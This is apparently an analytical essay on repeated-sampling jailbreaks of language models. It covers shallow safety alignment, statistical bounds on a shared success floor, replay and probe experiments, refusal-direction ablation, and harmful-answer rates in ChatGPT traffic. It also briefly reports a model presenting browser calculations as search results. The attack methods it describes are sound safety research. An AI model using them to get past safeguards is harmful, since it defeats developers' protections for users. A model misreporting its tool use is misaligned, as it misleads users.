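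These values of r may be too high for ordinary sampling. The supplied tokens came from answers by a jailbroken GPT-3.5 and were the start of harmful content. When a model strays from its usual refusal by chance, it may only produce a warning or a vague remark.

Qi and colleagues also tested repeated sampling with varied decoding settings, which is closer to the experiments on growth curves. Recovery training reduced the success rate from 54.9% to 11.3% on the same instructions. This fits their view that random sampling works by occasionally missing the refusal at the start, but doesn't prove it, because half of the new training examples were ordinary refusals, so the training may have lowered q as well as r. The training made the model only slightly less useful, as its win rate against a reference model on harmless instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

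### Later work on shallow training

The finding has held up, and later papers offer reasons for it. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that once an answer has begun as a refusal, even the original model would continue it as one. Training has little left to correct at later positions, so the learning signal concentrates on the tokens that start the refusal. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens receive stronger corrections because they affect every later prediction. If this is right, shallowness comes from training a model one token at a time, whichever alignment method the developer uses. Qi and colleagues had pointed to the data instead. People rarely write answers that start harmfully and then refuse, and a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening that reinforcement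 learning could penalise.

Training can nevertheless increase depth. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares training in stages with direct preference optimisation, a standard method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On the paper's measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe tokens, staged training raised the average between positions 20 and 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models. The models also became more resistant to attacks that supply the opening of an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that models hold a usable signal of harm well into a harmful answer. When the researchers inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn, the internal activations at those tokens separated harmful from harmless text, and the separation became clearer as the answer went on. The activations at the answer's own tokens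 contained much less of this signal, which may be why it does not stop the answer in normal use.

*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow. It trains a model to assess the request before answering. The effect of this training is spread over the assessment and peaks near the token that gives the decision. After that, the trained and untrained models become increasingly alike. The method removes the dependence on a few opening words, but a wrong decision would still lead to a mostly unrestrained answer. In terms of p = q·r, it lowers q, the chance of a wrong decision, while r may stay high.

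None of this establishes a minimum probability that all requests share. Shallow training explains how p can be far larger than it would be if every token were unlikely, but q may be 1 in 100 for one request and 1 in a billion for another.

### Testing for a common floor

Suppose that every request has a per-attempt rate of at least ε. Each request then withstands k attempts with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^k, and so does the average over requests:

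failure share after k attempts ≤ (1 − ε)^k.

Solving for ε gives an upper limit on any common floor, approximately

ε ≤ −ln(failure share)/k.

After 10,000 attempts each on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22% of the requests had still not produced a harmful response. Any minimum probability shared by all the requests can therefore be at most about −ln(0.22)/10,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per attempt, or 1 in 6,600. The table applies the same calculation to other results from Hughes and colleagues.

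| Model and input | Attempts | Failure share | Highest possible common floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, text | 10,000 | 6% | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| GPT-4o, text | 10,000 | 11% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, text | 10,000 | 22% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, text | 10,000 | 50% | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, text in an image | 7,200 | 67% | 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, text in an image | 7,200 | 75% | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

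A minimum probability that applies regardless of wording should also apply to images, so for the last two models the lower of their limits is the relevant one. The limits assume that the measured failure shares are exact. For typed text on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, allowing for chance variation in a set of 159 requests raises the limit to about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴.

Even at its upper limit, a shared minimum probability would explain little of the observed success. If every request had a success rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per attempt, only 1.5% would succeed within 100 attempts, but 41% did on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of the requests that succeeded within 100 attempts must have had rates far above any shared minimum.

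For a single request, the limit is looser. If a request succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance that 10,000 attempts all fail is (1 − p)^10,000, which drops to 5% when p is about 3 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 3,300. This is the 95% upper limit on the success rate of a request that never succeeds in 10,000 attempts. Shorter tests give much looser limits. In Anthropic's browsing test of Claude Opus 5, all ten attempts failed in 118 scenarios, which gives a 95% upper limit of about 26% for each scenario.

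Pooling the failed attempts on unbroken requests doesn't give a valid upper limit on their success rate, because those requests were selected for having failed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had about 35 of them, with 350,000 failed attempts in total, so pooling would give a limit of 3/350,000, or less than 1 in 100,000. But if all 159 requests had a success rate of exactly 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per attempt, about 35 would still have remained unbroken after 10,000 attempts by luck, and the pooled limit would be too low by a factor of 17. The calculation becomes valid if a tester makes another 10,000 attempts at each of those 35 requests and counts only the new attempts. If all of them failed, any common minimum probability would have to be below 9 in a million. This test would take far fewer attempts than a longer run on the whole set.

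False alarms in grading make harmful answers look easier to get, so the calculated limit is higher than it needs to be but still holds. Missed harmful answers make the limit too low, and therefore invalid. In Biroli's hand-labelled sample, the HarmBench classifier caught only about 30% of the harmful answers that at least one of his two judges had flagged, while Granite caught 85%. A judge that catches 30% of harmful answers makes the limit about a third of what it should be.

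One of Biroli's runs appears to show a minimum rate shared by all requests, but this is mainly due to false alarms by the judge, Granite. On the 3-billion-parameter model, Granite flagged at least 90 of the 10,000 responses (0.9%) to each of the 400 requests. Most of its flags on the hardest requests were false alarms, and the HarmBench classifier, scoring the same responses, found no successes for five requests.

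### What each growth curve implies

The upper limit on ε falls as attempts accumulate. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was 0.53% after 100 attempts and 0.015% after 10,000. If the power law continued indefinitely, the limit would go to zero and no common floor would be possible, however small, because (1 − ε)^k falls exponentially and eventually drops below any power of k.

If Claude 3.5 Sonnet's curve kept falling with its estimated exponent of 0.28, ruling out a floor of 1 in 100,000 would take about 240,000 attempts, 24 times as many as Hughes and colleagues made. About 15 of the 159 requests would still not have produced a harmful response by then. Ruling out a floor of 1 in a million would take more attempts and leave fewer of these requests as evidence.

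Biroli's log-normal curve falls faster than any power law but more slowly than any exponential, and it also includes requests with rates arbitrarily close to zero. There would therefore be no common floor if either of the two competing curves continued for ever.

A curve that truly ends in an exponential would be compatible with a minimum probability. In the formula from *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, the exponential factor appears when even the safest cases have some "irreducible unsafe mass", and the size of that mass is the minimum. But an exponential end does not prove that a minimum exists, because the curve for any finite test set ends that way once the single hardest request dominates. The paper also found the exponential under strong adversarial strings. Without a string, the highest safe probability for Llama 3.2 3B was close to 1, so any minimum would be close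 to zero. A minimum that appears only when an optimised string is added to the request does not hold for every wording.

### Has every request succeeded?

No experiment with a leading model has shown that repeated sampling eventually succeeds on every harmful request, though the idea of a universal minimum rests partly on that impression. Hughes and colleagues write only that their method "may eventually jailbreak any target request". In their tests with typed text, about 17 of the 159 requests still failed after 10,000 attempts each on GPT-4o, 35 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 80 on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

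Biroli's results for 400 requests, also with 10,000 attempts each, show how much the answer depends on the judge. The table lists how many requests never succeeded.

| Model | Granite | HarmBench | Both judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0 | 5 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 25 | 43 |

According to Granite, the most lenient judge, every request succeeds on the smaller model. Under the strictest labels, about one request in ten fails on either model. Neither result is conclusive, because Granite raises many false alarms and the stricter labels miss some harmful answers. A few of the 43 requests labelled as failures may therefore have succeeded.

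His fitted curve for the 7-billion-parameter model under the strictest labels predicts that fewer than one of the 400 requests would still be without a success after a million attempts. This extrapolates by a factor of 100 for a small open model, with the noise set to make success fairly common. For a better-protected model, the same kind of curve could put the last successes at billions of attempts, or a decoder's cut-off could reduce some rates to exactly zero. A test of 10,000 attempts could not distinguish between these two cases.

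The answer also depends on what counts as the behaviour. Hughes and colleagues accepted any relevant information, even if it was incomplete, and a model may meet that standard fairly often once it stops refusing. If the request calls for knowledge that the model doesn't have, the model could give a complete and correct answer only by sampling the right tokens by chance, even if it never refused. The probability of that could be as low as the 10⁻¹²⁰⁰ in the softmax argument.

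## Do successes come from sampling noise or from inputs that reliably elicit compliance?

Counting successes puts an upper limit on any chance success rate that all requests share, but it does not show whether a particular success came from random sampling or from effective wording. Researchers can distinguish the two by turning off sampling randomness, resubmitting inputs that worked, and examining the model's internal state before it answers.

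### What each account predicts

A single noise rate shared by all requests is too low to explain most successes. A looser version of the noise account gives each request its own success rate per attempt, which rewording doesn't change. If some inputs reliably elicit compliance, the success rate varies widely among wordings of the same request, and a few wordings produce most of the successes.

| Test | If wording makes no difference | If a few wordings are far more effective |
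|---|---|---|
| Resampling the original wording | Works as well as fresh rewordings | Works less well, unless the original is an effective wording |
| Temperature 0 | Almost no successes | Many successes remain |
| Resubmitting a wording that worked | Succeeds at the request's average rate | Succeeds far more often than average |
| Difficulty across models | May or may not agree | May or may not agree |
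| Quality of the harmful answers | Normal, if noise affects only the opening | Normal |
| Internal state before the answer | Does not predict which rewordings succeed | Predicts which rewordings succeed |

Difficulty and answer quality do little to distinguish sampling noise from inputs that reliably elicit compliance, because after shallow safety training, one stray opening token can be enough to make a model write an ordinary harmful answer. The other four tests are more informative.

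### Rewording and plain resampling

Hughes and colleagues sampled 500 answers to the original wording of each of 159 requests, at a temperature of 1, and compared the results with those from 500 rewordings. Rewording was much better at eliciting harmful answers on every model and in every medium.

The size of rewording's advantage over plain resampling is less certain. The paper's discussion section gives success rates after 500 rewordings of 24% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 56% for GPT-4o and 68% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 3.5, 22 and 3.5 times the rates for plain resampling. But the paper's cost table lists 66% for GPT-4o and 57% for Claude, so the discussion has probably swapped the two models. If so, the 22-fold gain is for Claude, where plain resampling would have succeeded on about 4 of the 159 requests and rewording on about 90.

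For requests shown as text in an image, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave no harmful answer in 500 attempts at each unaltered image. That makes 79,500 failures in a row. Since this total covers every request and leaves none out, pooling the attempts is valid here, and it puts the average rate below about 4 in 100,000. (The paper's figure of 56% for altered images after 500 attempts must be a slip, because the same model reached only 33% after 7,200.)

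Success could still grow faster with rewording simply because every alteration raises the success rate by the same amount, in which case no rewording would work better than another. One can test this by keeping a single alteration fixed and resampling it. If p is the chance that one answer to a given rewording succeeds, the probability that k answers to one randomly chosen rewording all fail is E[(1 − p)^k], where E is the average over rewordings. With a fresh rewording for each answer, the probability is (1 − E[p])^k. The first probability is never smaller than the second, as Biroli also shows, and the two are equal only if every rewording has the same p or if k is 1.

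Hughes and colleagues ran a version of this test on spoken requests. When they used the same alteration in every attempt, the attack success rate still rose over 480 attempts, but much more slowly than when they varied the alteration. This result is suggestive but not decisive, because the fixed alteration may have been an ineffective one.

### Switching off the sampling noise

At a temperature of 0, a harmful answer cannot appear by chance, except through rounding effects on the server, which Hughes and colleagues consider small. A reworded prompt therefore succeeds only if it makes the harmful answer the model's default.

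The researchers repeated the full text experiment at temperature 0. The success rate after 10,000 rewordings fell by only 0.7 percentage points for Claude 3 Opus, from 92% at temperature 1. The largest fall was for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which dropped 27.7 points from 50%. Resampling the unaltered requests 500 times at temperature 0 almost never succeeded on any model except Gemini 1.5 Pro. Results for images were similar to those for text, but success rates for speech fell more. The researchers suspect that the speech models filter their input heavily, which would weaken the effect of the alterations.

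This is hard to explain by sampling noise. If a compliant opening had a probability of 1 in 10,000 under every wording, it would never be the top token, and the success rate at temperature 0 would be close to zero. For most of the requests that Claude 3 Opus answered harmfully, the 10,000 rewordings evidently included at least one that made compliance the default. The default can still have a probability below 50%, since a compliant opening at 40% is the top choice if two different refusal openings have 30% each.

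Biroli studied intermediate temperatures on Qwen 2.5 3B, using 100 requests and five settings from 0.5 to 1.5. He writes the rate for one rewording as

p = exp(−α − η/T),

where T is the temperature. The number α is a barrier that belongs to the request, and η, which is never negative, is a further barrier that depends on the rewording. The first barrier stayed about the same at all five temperatures, while the effect of the second shrank as the temperature rose. When he used the results at T = 1 to predict the other temperatures, his formula had an error 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than one in which temperature affected both barriers.

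At this model's average α of 1.81, no rewording of a typical request can have a rate above e^(−1.81), or 16%. A rewording at that maximum keeps its rate when the temperature falls to 0.5, but one with a rate of 1% drops to 0.06%. Lowering the temperature therefore removes the lucky successes first and leaves those from the most effective wordings. However, the formula must fail at some temperature below 0.5, because it predicts that practically all successes disappear as T approaches 0, and many remained in the larger experiment.

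### Resubmitting a wording that worked

Hughes and colleagues also took the rewordings that had produced harmful answers and sampled each 100 more times. The table shows how often, on average, they produced harmful answers again.

| Model | Text, temperature 1 | Text, temperature 0 | Text in an image, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% | 27.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% | 23.3% |
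| GPT-4o mini | 26.4% | 28.7% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% | 29.3% |

The paper summarizes these results inconsistently. One passage gives an overall replay rate of about 20%, another gives 30% for text, and a caption gives 32% at temperature 1 and 47% at temperature 0. The six models in the table average 29% and 33%, so the individual models' values are safer to rely on.

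At temperature 0, most wordings worked either nearly every time or nearly never. Some such split is inevitable when decoding is almost deterministic, but the share of wordings that kept working is informative. It must have been about half for the two Claude models and about 15% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. If the original successes had been lucky draws from a low, uniform rate, hardly any of the wordings would have worked at temperature 0.

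The researchers instead conclude that repeated sampling exploits randomness in the system and does not discover reliable harmful patterns, because a successful wording usually fails when someone tries it again. Elsewhere in the paper, they give equal weight to randomness and to the variety that rewording adds to the input. Their conclusion depends on how often a repeated wording should succeed under each explanation, which they do not calculate.

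### Successful wordings are a biased sample

An attempt is more likely to succeed on a wording with a high p. A wording with a rate of 0.5 is 500 times as likely to produce a success as one with a rate of 0.001, so the wordings that worked are not typical of all those tried. To find the expected replay rate, each wording's rate has to be weighted by its chance of having succeeded, which is p itself. The result is

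replay rate = E[p²] / E[p] = m + Var(p)/m,

where m is the average rate over rewordings and Var(p) is the variance.

If every rewording has the same success rate, the variance is zero and the replay rate equals the average rate, m. With m = 0.001, a successful wording would then work again once in a thousand attempts. A replay rate of 0.3 with the same average requires a standard deviation 17 times as large as the average. Success rates can therefore differ enormously between wordings even if a successful wording usually fails when replayed.

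Easy requests complicate the comparison because they often succeed under any wording. *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025), which tests a filter against repeated sampling, reports 26,946 successes in 795,000 attempts on Llama 3 8B, an average rate of 3.4%. A random sample of those successes would consist mostly of easy requests, so replaying it would give a rate above 3.4% even if wording made no difference. Hughes and colleagues' design reduces this problem because each run stopped at its first success, so each request that succeeded contributed only one wording.

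Under the noise account, with one wording per broken request, the average replay rate can be no higher than the average per-attempt rate across all requests divided by the share of requests that broke. This per-attempt rate can be estimated by extending the published growth curves back to a single reworded attempt. For each model, the table uses the higher of two estimates, one based on the results at 50 and 100 attempts and the other on those at 100 and 10,000.

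| Model | Average rate of one reworded attempt (estimate) | Highest replay rate if wording makes no difference | Measured replay rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 6% | 24% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.5% | 15% |

The estimates are rough, but doubling them would still leave large gaps. Gemini 1.5 Pro's successes are the least reliable in absolute terms, but its gap is the largest relative to the prediction. So the low replay rates are evidence against the noise account, although the researchers took them as support for it.

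A Beta distribution shows how concentrated the successes may be. A mean rate of 0.001 and a replay rate of 0.3 correspond to parameters of about 0.0023 and 2.34. In this example, 97% of rewordings have a success rate below one in a million, and the other 3% produce nearly all the successes.

| Rewordings with a rate above | How common they are | Share of all successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 125 | 98% |
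| 10% | about 1 in 350 | 78% |
| 50% | about 1 in 3,200 | 20% |

The mean and replay rate do not determine this distribution, however. Both would be the same if 3 rewordings in 10,000 always worked and each of the others worked 7 times in 10,000. In that case, 70% of the successes would come from rewordings that rarely work. The individual replay rates would distinguish the two cases, because they spread over the whole range under the Beta distribution but are all either 100% or close to zero in the second case.

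For speech, Hughes and colleagues resampled each successful recording 200 times on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The recordings succeeded again about 15% of the time on average, but the median was only about 2%, so luck played a large part in at least half of the successes. Even a 2% rate cannot be common to all requests, because every request would then have succeeded well before 7,200 attempts, and 29% still had not. It could be the ordinary rate for some of the easier requests, in which case wording had little to do with those successes.

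### How much of the randomness comes from the wording

The outcome of one reworded attempt is random in two ways, because the attacker draws a wording and the model then draws an answer. The total variance divides accordingly:

m(1 − m) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p).

The first term on the right is the variance from sampling the answer, and the second is the variance from the choice of wording. In the Beta example, sampling accounts for 70% of the variance and wording for 30%. Sampling can thus be the larger source of variance even though fewer than 1% of the wordings produce 98% of the successes. Hughes and colleagues' conclusion correctly describes what happens when a successful wording is tried again, but it does not imply that successes are spread evenly over the wordings.

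The related distinction between bias and variance gives an even less reliable answer. Bias is the part of the error that remains in a system's average output, and variance is the part that changes from one run to the next. If the correct response is always to refuse, a refusal counts as 0 and a harmful answer as 1, and harmful answers occur at rate m, then the mean squared error is also m. It is the sum of a squared bias of m² and a variance of m(1 − m), so bias makes up a share m of the error. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the error is 99.9% variance, whatever causes the harmful answers.

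For a single wording with p = 0.9, the same calculation attributes 90% of the error to bias. The split is informative only for a fixed input. If an analyst first averages over all wordings, almost all of the error can appear to be variance even when the model is consistently harmful on a few of them.

### Measuring every rewording

Biroli's experiments avoid the selection problem because he sampled many answers to every rewording, whether or not it had worked. He drew 300 answers per rewording for the two safety-trained Qwen models and 20 or 32 for the others, and used the counts to estimate how p varies among the rewordings of each request. We can calculate the expected replay rate for a typical request from his fitted averages.

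| Model | Average rate | Expected replay rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, safety-trained | 1.3% | 11% | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety-trained | 7.7% | 40% | 5.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, safety-trained | 4.7% | 15% | 3.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, safety-trained | 4.9% | 6.7% | 1.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base model | 50% | 54% | 1.1 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that the wording made no difference. The ratios for Llama and the larger Qwen model are far from 1, but Gemma's is close, so the noise account is nearly right for Gemma. Of Biroli's two barriers, Gemma relies mainly on the one that belongs to the request, and Llama on the one that changes with each rewording. He suggests that different training methods may be responsible but does not test this.

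These values depend on the strength of the noise he used to alter the requests, which he adjusted for each model, and on the labels from Granite, the judge with many false alarms. With labels from the stricter HarmBench classifier, the typical request on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model has an average rate of 0.15% and an expected replay rate of 0.9%. The ratio between them rises to 6, so the wording matters more, but even an effective wording seldom works. This fits neither of the two simple accounts, because rates vary a lot between wordings, yet few wordings of a typical request would reach a substantial rate. The classifier misses many harmful answers, so the true rates are probably higher, though they may still be only a few per cent.

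The base model in the last row has had no training to refuse. Granite judged about half of its answers harmful, and the way a request was altered hardly mattered. Harmful answers were therefore common before training, so sampling noise does not have to create them from nothing. In the safety-trained version of the same model, the barrier belonging to the request was 3.8 times as high on average, and its spread across requests was 5.2 times as large. The ratio rises from 1.1 before training to 8.2 after it, which shows that training suppressed harmful answers under some wordings more than others rather than leaving them at a low uniform rate.

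### Hard requests and patternless successes

The same requests tend to take many attempts across different models. Hughes and colleagues ranked the 159 requests by the number of attempts each one took and compared the rankings between models. The rank correlation was typically 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. This is almost as high as the correlation between repeated runs of GPT-4o mini with different random seeds, which was only 0.78 and 0.86 because luck partly determines which attempt first succeeds. The exception was the version of Llama hardened with circuit breaking, whose ranking correlated with the others at 0.3 to 0.5.

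If there were a strict noise floor, every request would be equally difficult and the rankings would be unrelated. The correlations rule this out as a full explanation. They are compatible with the looser noise account, since an obviously dangerous request could have a low rate on every model under every wording. Despite the correlations, the number of attempts a given request needed often differed between models by several orders of magnitude.

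The researchers looked for features that the successful alterations had in common and found almost none. When they gave models lists of successful and failed rewordings, the models identified no difference between the two. For speech, they trained a classifier on the values of each alteration and a numerical description of the original recording. Given one success and one failure, it identified the success about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also applied 480 alterations to every spoken request, and none worked on more than 4% of the requests.

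Successful recordings also worked less often after small changes. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, playing the speech 10% faster before making the same alteration cut the replay rate to about a tenth. Adding "please" and "thanks" cut it from 14.6% to 2.5%. Producing the altered file again, which changed the waveform inaudibly, reduced the rate to 9.7%.

Small changes to the recordings lowered the success rate, which is evidence against sampling noise, although the lack of a pattern seems to favour it. If success depended only on the random draw of the answer, these changes would not have affected the rate. The drop shows that the original recordings had unusually high success rates, which slightly altered versions shared only in part.

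### The model's state before it answers

Biroli tested whether the outcome depends on the input by predicting the outcome before the model had written anything. Each layer of a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. He took this list at the last token of the reworded request, in layer 30 of the 36 layers of Qwen 2.5 3B. He then trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict the logarithm of each rewording's success rate relative to the average for its request.

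He measured those rates with 1,000 answers per rewording on 60 requests. On requests held out of its training, the probe explained 69% of the variance in the log rates (R² = 0.69). If all rewordings of a request had the same rate, there would have been nothing to predict, and R² would have been about zero.

The result also held for other models, to varying degrees. Probes at the best layer reached 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.70 for the safety-trained Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.19 for Gemma 2 9B. For Gemma, even a perfect probe could have reached only about 0.44, because there were few answers per rewording. A low value is still expected for Gemma, since the rewordings barely differ in their effect on it. Probes on the initial list of numbers, before any processing, predicted nothing in any of the models, so the relevant difference between rewordings arises as the model processes the text.

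To test whether the probe had detected a cause of compliance, Biroli changed the random noise in a set of requests so that the probe's reading rose by about one standard deviation. This raised the share of answers flagged as harmful from 5.6% to 16.4%. A shift the other way lowered it to 2.2%, while shifts of the same size in random directions left it almost unchanged. Pushing the model's internal numbers directly along the probe's direction by the same amount had about one-thirtieth of the effect that these natural differences would suggest. The probe therefore measures one part of a wider change in the model's state.

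Most of these results use Granite's labels, and a probe can learn to predict both the model's behaviour and the judge's mistakes. For about 1% of the rewordings, the model's activations at the last token were more than twenty times their usual size. Granite flagged 65% of the answers to these inputs as harmful, while the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.4%. Judged by Granite alone, these inputs would look like a rare and highly effective reachable mode, although the answers were probably harmless. Biroli left nearly all such cases out of the test with altered noise. He also repeated that test with the stricter labels and found an effect in the same direction, about half as strong.

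### Refusal inside the model

The probe's success fits earlier evidence that refusal depends on a simple internal signal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues averaged a model's internal activations on harmful instructions and on harmless ones, then took the difference between the two averages as a direction in activation space. When they removed this direction from the model's processing, chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions largely stopped refusing and gave unsafe answers. When they added it, the models refused harmless instructions too.

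If one signal controls refusal, a random rewording may succeed because it happens to weaken that signal. The model would then answer as it would any other question, without having to sample a series of unlikely tokens. But Arditi and colleagues changed the model's internals directly, so their experiment doesn't show whether any text a user could type has the same effect, or how rare such text is.

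Later papers have complicated the idea that refusal has a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals due to lack of ability or information. Yet steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of internal features that all the kinds share, with further features that affect the style of the refusal.

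*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, reviews two more results. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated the signal that an instruction is harmful from the signal to refuse it, and found that the harmfulness signal can persist under a jailbreak that prevents refusal. If rewordings work the same way, they prevent refusal without removing the harmfulness signal. This is untested for random surface changes, which may also succeed by making the request harder to recognise.

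### What the quality of the answers can show

Hughes and colleagues describe most of the successes as comprehensive and egregious, whereas noise running through a whole answer would make it incoherent. Their procedure somewhat favoured such answers, because it excluded responses of 50 words or fewer and those that merely repeated the request.

A coherent answer rules out noise that garbles the whole response, but not a single stray token at the start. A better test would compare the accuracy of these answers with that of the same model's answers when it does not refuse at all. Equal accuracy would suggest that the rewording had affected only the refusal. Lower accuracy would be harder to interpret, because heavily altered text is hard to read and could make answers worse even on a harmless subject. Biroli saw an extreme case of this when he increased the noise and answers began to lose coherence.

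### A mode or a ragged boundary

The tests on text make it unlikely that most successes against 2024 models were lucky samples from wordings that all had the same success rate. Rewordings differ greatly in their effect, and some make the model comply by default, so repeated attempts can find inputs that reliably elicit compliance. In small open models, the difference between rewordings can be measured before the answer begins.

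The word "mode" may suggest more order than the evidence supports. Training determines which inputs a model refuses and which it answers only near the examples it includes. Elsewhere, small pockets of inputs that the model answers may be scattered among those it refuses, and random changes to a request would occasionally land in one. The pockets would have nothing in common, a change that worked for one request would fail for others, and a slight further change would often lead back to a refusal. Hughes and colleagues found all three.

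If a certain phrase or format reliably made a model comply, it would work for many requests and keep working despite small changes elsewhere in the text, and an investigator could find it by comparing successes with failures. The searches found no such feature for random surface changes. Many-shot prompts come closer, since the same series of examples raises the compliance rate for many different requests.

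Biroli's probe complicates the objection. The effective rewordings share no visible feature, but the probe identifies them using a single weighted sum of the model's internal activations, even for requests it wasn't trained on. The pockets may look scattered in the space of texts because many unrelated changes in wording push the same internal quantity past a threshold.

So far this evidence comes from small open models, and mainly from noise that no user could type. The only data for leading commercial models are replay rates from 2024, with one wording per request. Developers could repeat Biroli's measurement on their own systems by drawing several hundred answers to each of many rewordings, including those that failed the first time. If compliance rates varied widely and the model's internal state predicted them across requests, that would point to a common mechanism. If they varied just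 as widely but were predictable from the internal state only within a single request, the ragged boundary would be the better description.

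## How often does ordinary use reach these outputs?

A model's attack success curve gives almost no information about how often its ordinary users receive harmful answers. Suppose that one query in 10,000 asks for help with serious harm, and that the model complies with such a query once in 1,000 times. Ordinary use then produces one such harmful answer per 10 million queries, while an attacker who tries one of these requests 10,000 times is almost certain to succeed. Calculating either number from the other requires knowing how common such requests are.

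In ordinary use, the rate of harmful answers is the average of p over all the queries people send, not over a fixed list of harmful requests. This average depends mostly on the queries with the highest p. A single query with p = 0.3 adds as much to it as 300,000 queries with p = 1 in a million. The failure share after many attempts depends instead on the requests with the lowest p, so the exponent b does not predict the rate in ordinary use.

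### Rates in ChatGPT traffic

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured such rates directly in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. A GPT-5 model graded the last answer in each conversation. The table gives harmful answers per 100,000 for GPT-5.4.

| Category | Real traffic | Forecast from older conversations | Prompts chosen because they had caused trouble |
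|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 6,700 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 21,000 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 5,700 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 2,900 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 16,900 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 1,300 |

The last column comes from a standard OpenAI test made up of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. The test rate is about 60 times the traffic rate for sexual content and more than 1,200 times for violence. For non-violent wrongdoing the test rate is zero, although the behaviour does occur in traffic. No single factor can therefore convert test rates into traffic rates.

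The test also predicts trends in ordinary use poorly. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the rate of violent wrongdoing in ordinary use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000, while the rate on the difficult prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. Across three releases, 13 of the rates for disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the rate on the difficult prompts moved in the same direction for only 7 of them.

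To make the forecasts, Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with an older model, removed the last answer and had the new model write it instead. This method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the same 13 cases, and its estimates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For GPT-5.4, however, it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, partly because many rates hardly changed. Its worst forecast was for how often the model used the web browser as a calculator but presented the result as coming from a search, with a predicted rate of 1.7 per 100,000 and a real rate of 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test environment and the live product, not to changes in what users asked.

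A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 20,000 would add 5 per 100,000 to a category's measured rate, which is more than the measured rate for self-harm. The data also exclude business customers, developers who use OpenAI's API, and conversations with attached files.

In the median category, rates varied more over the course of a single model's deployment than they changed when the next model replaced it. Some of this variation may come from updates to the product's standing instructions rather than from changes in traffic.

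Outsiders can run a rougher version of the forecast. Forecasts based on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data.

This method is unlikely to find rarer behaviours. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. To look for new kinds of misbehaviour, the researchers examined about 700,000 answers and assumed that they would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, they could reliably detect only behaviours that occur at least about 3 times per 100,000 answers.

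### Three harmful answers in a million

A count of harmful answers in ordinary use, like a count of successes under attack, doesn't show how the risk is distributed across queries. Suppose a developer finds three harmful answers among a million queries. Every query may have had a 3 in a million probability of producing a harmful answer, or ten queries may have had a probability of 0.3 and the rest almost zero. Both cases give three harmful answers on average.

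Counting harmful answers over more queries would not show which case is true. If queries arrive independently from the same traffic and each receives one answer, the chance that the next answer is harmful is 3 in a million in either case. The total number of harmful answers therefore has the same distribution in both cases, for any number of queries.

The developer can tell the cases apart by sampling 100 new answers to each of the three inputs that produced harmful answers. If the model has the same small harmful rate on every input, the expected number of harmful answers among the 300 is 0.0009, so there will almost certainly be none. If the model has a few bad inputs, there will be about 90. Each replay has to include the whole conversation and any standing instructions, because these are part of the input. High replay rates after attacks do not establish which case applies to ordinary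 traffic, where nobody has searched for a wording that works.

The difference matters when traffic changes. If a new use of the product makes the bad inputs 100 times as common, the second developer will see about 300 harmful answers per million queries. With a uniform rate, the number would stay at three. Further training or a filter can also target a few recognisable inputs, but there is no particular input to target when all of them carry the same risk.

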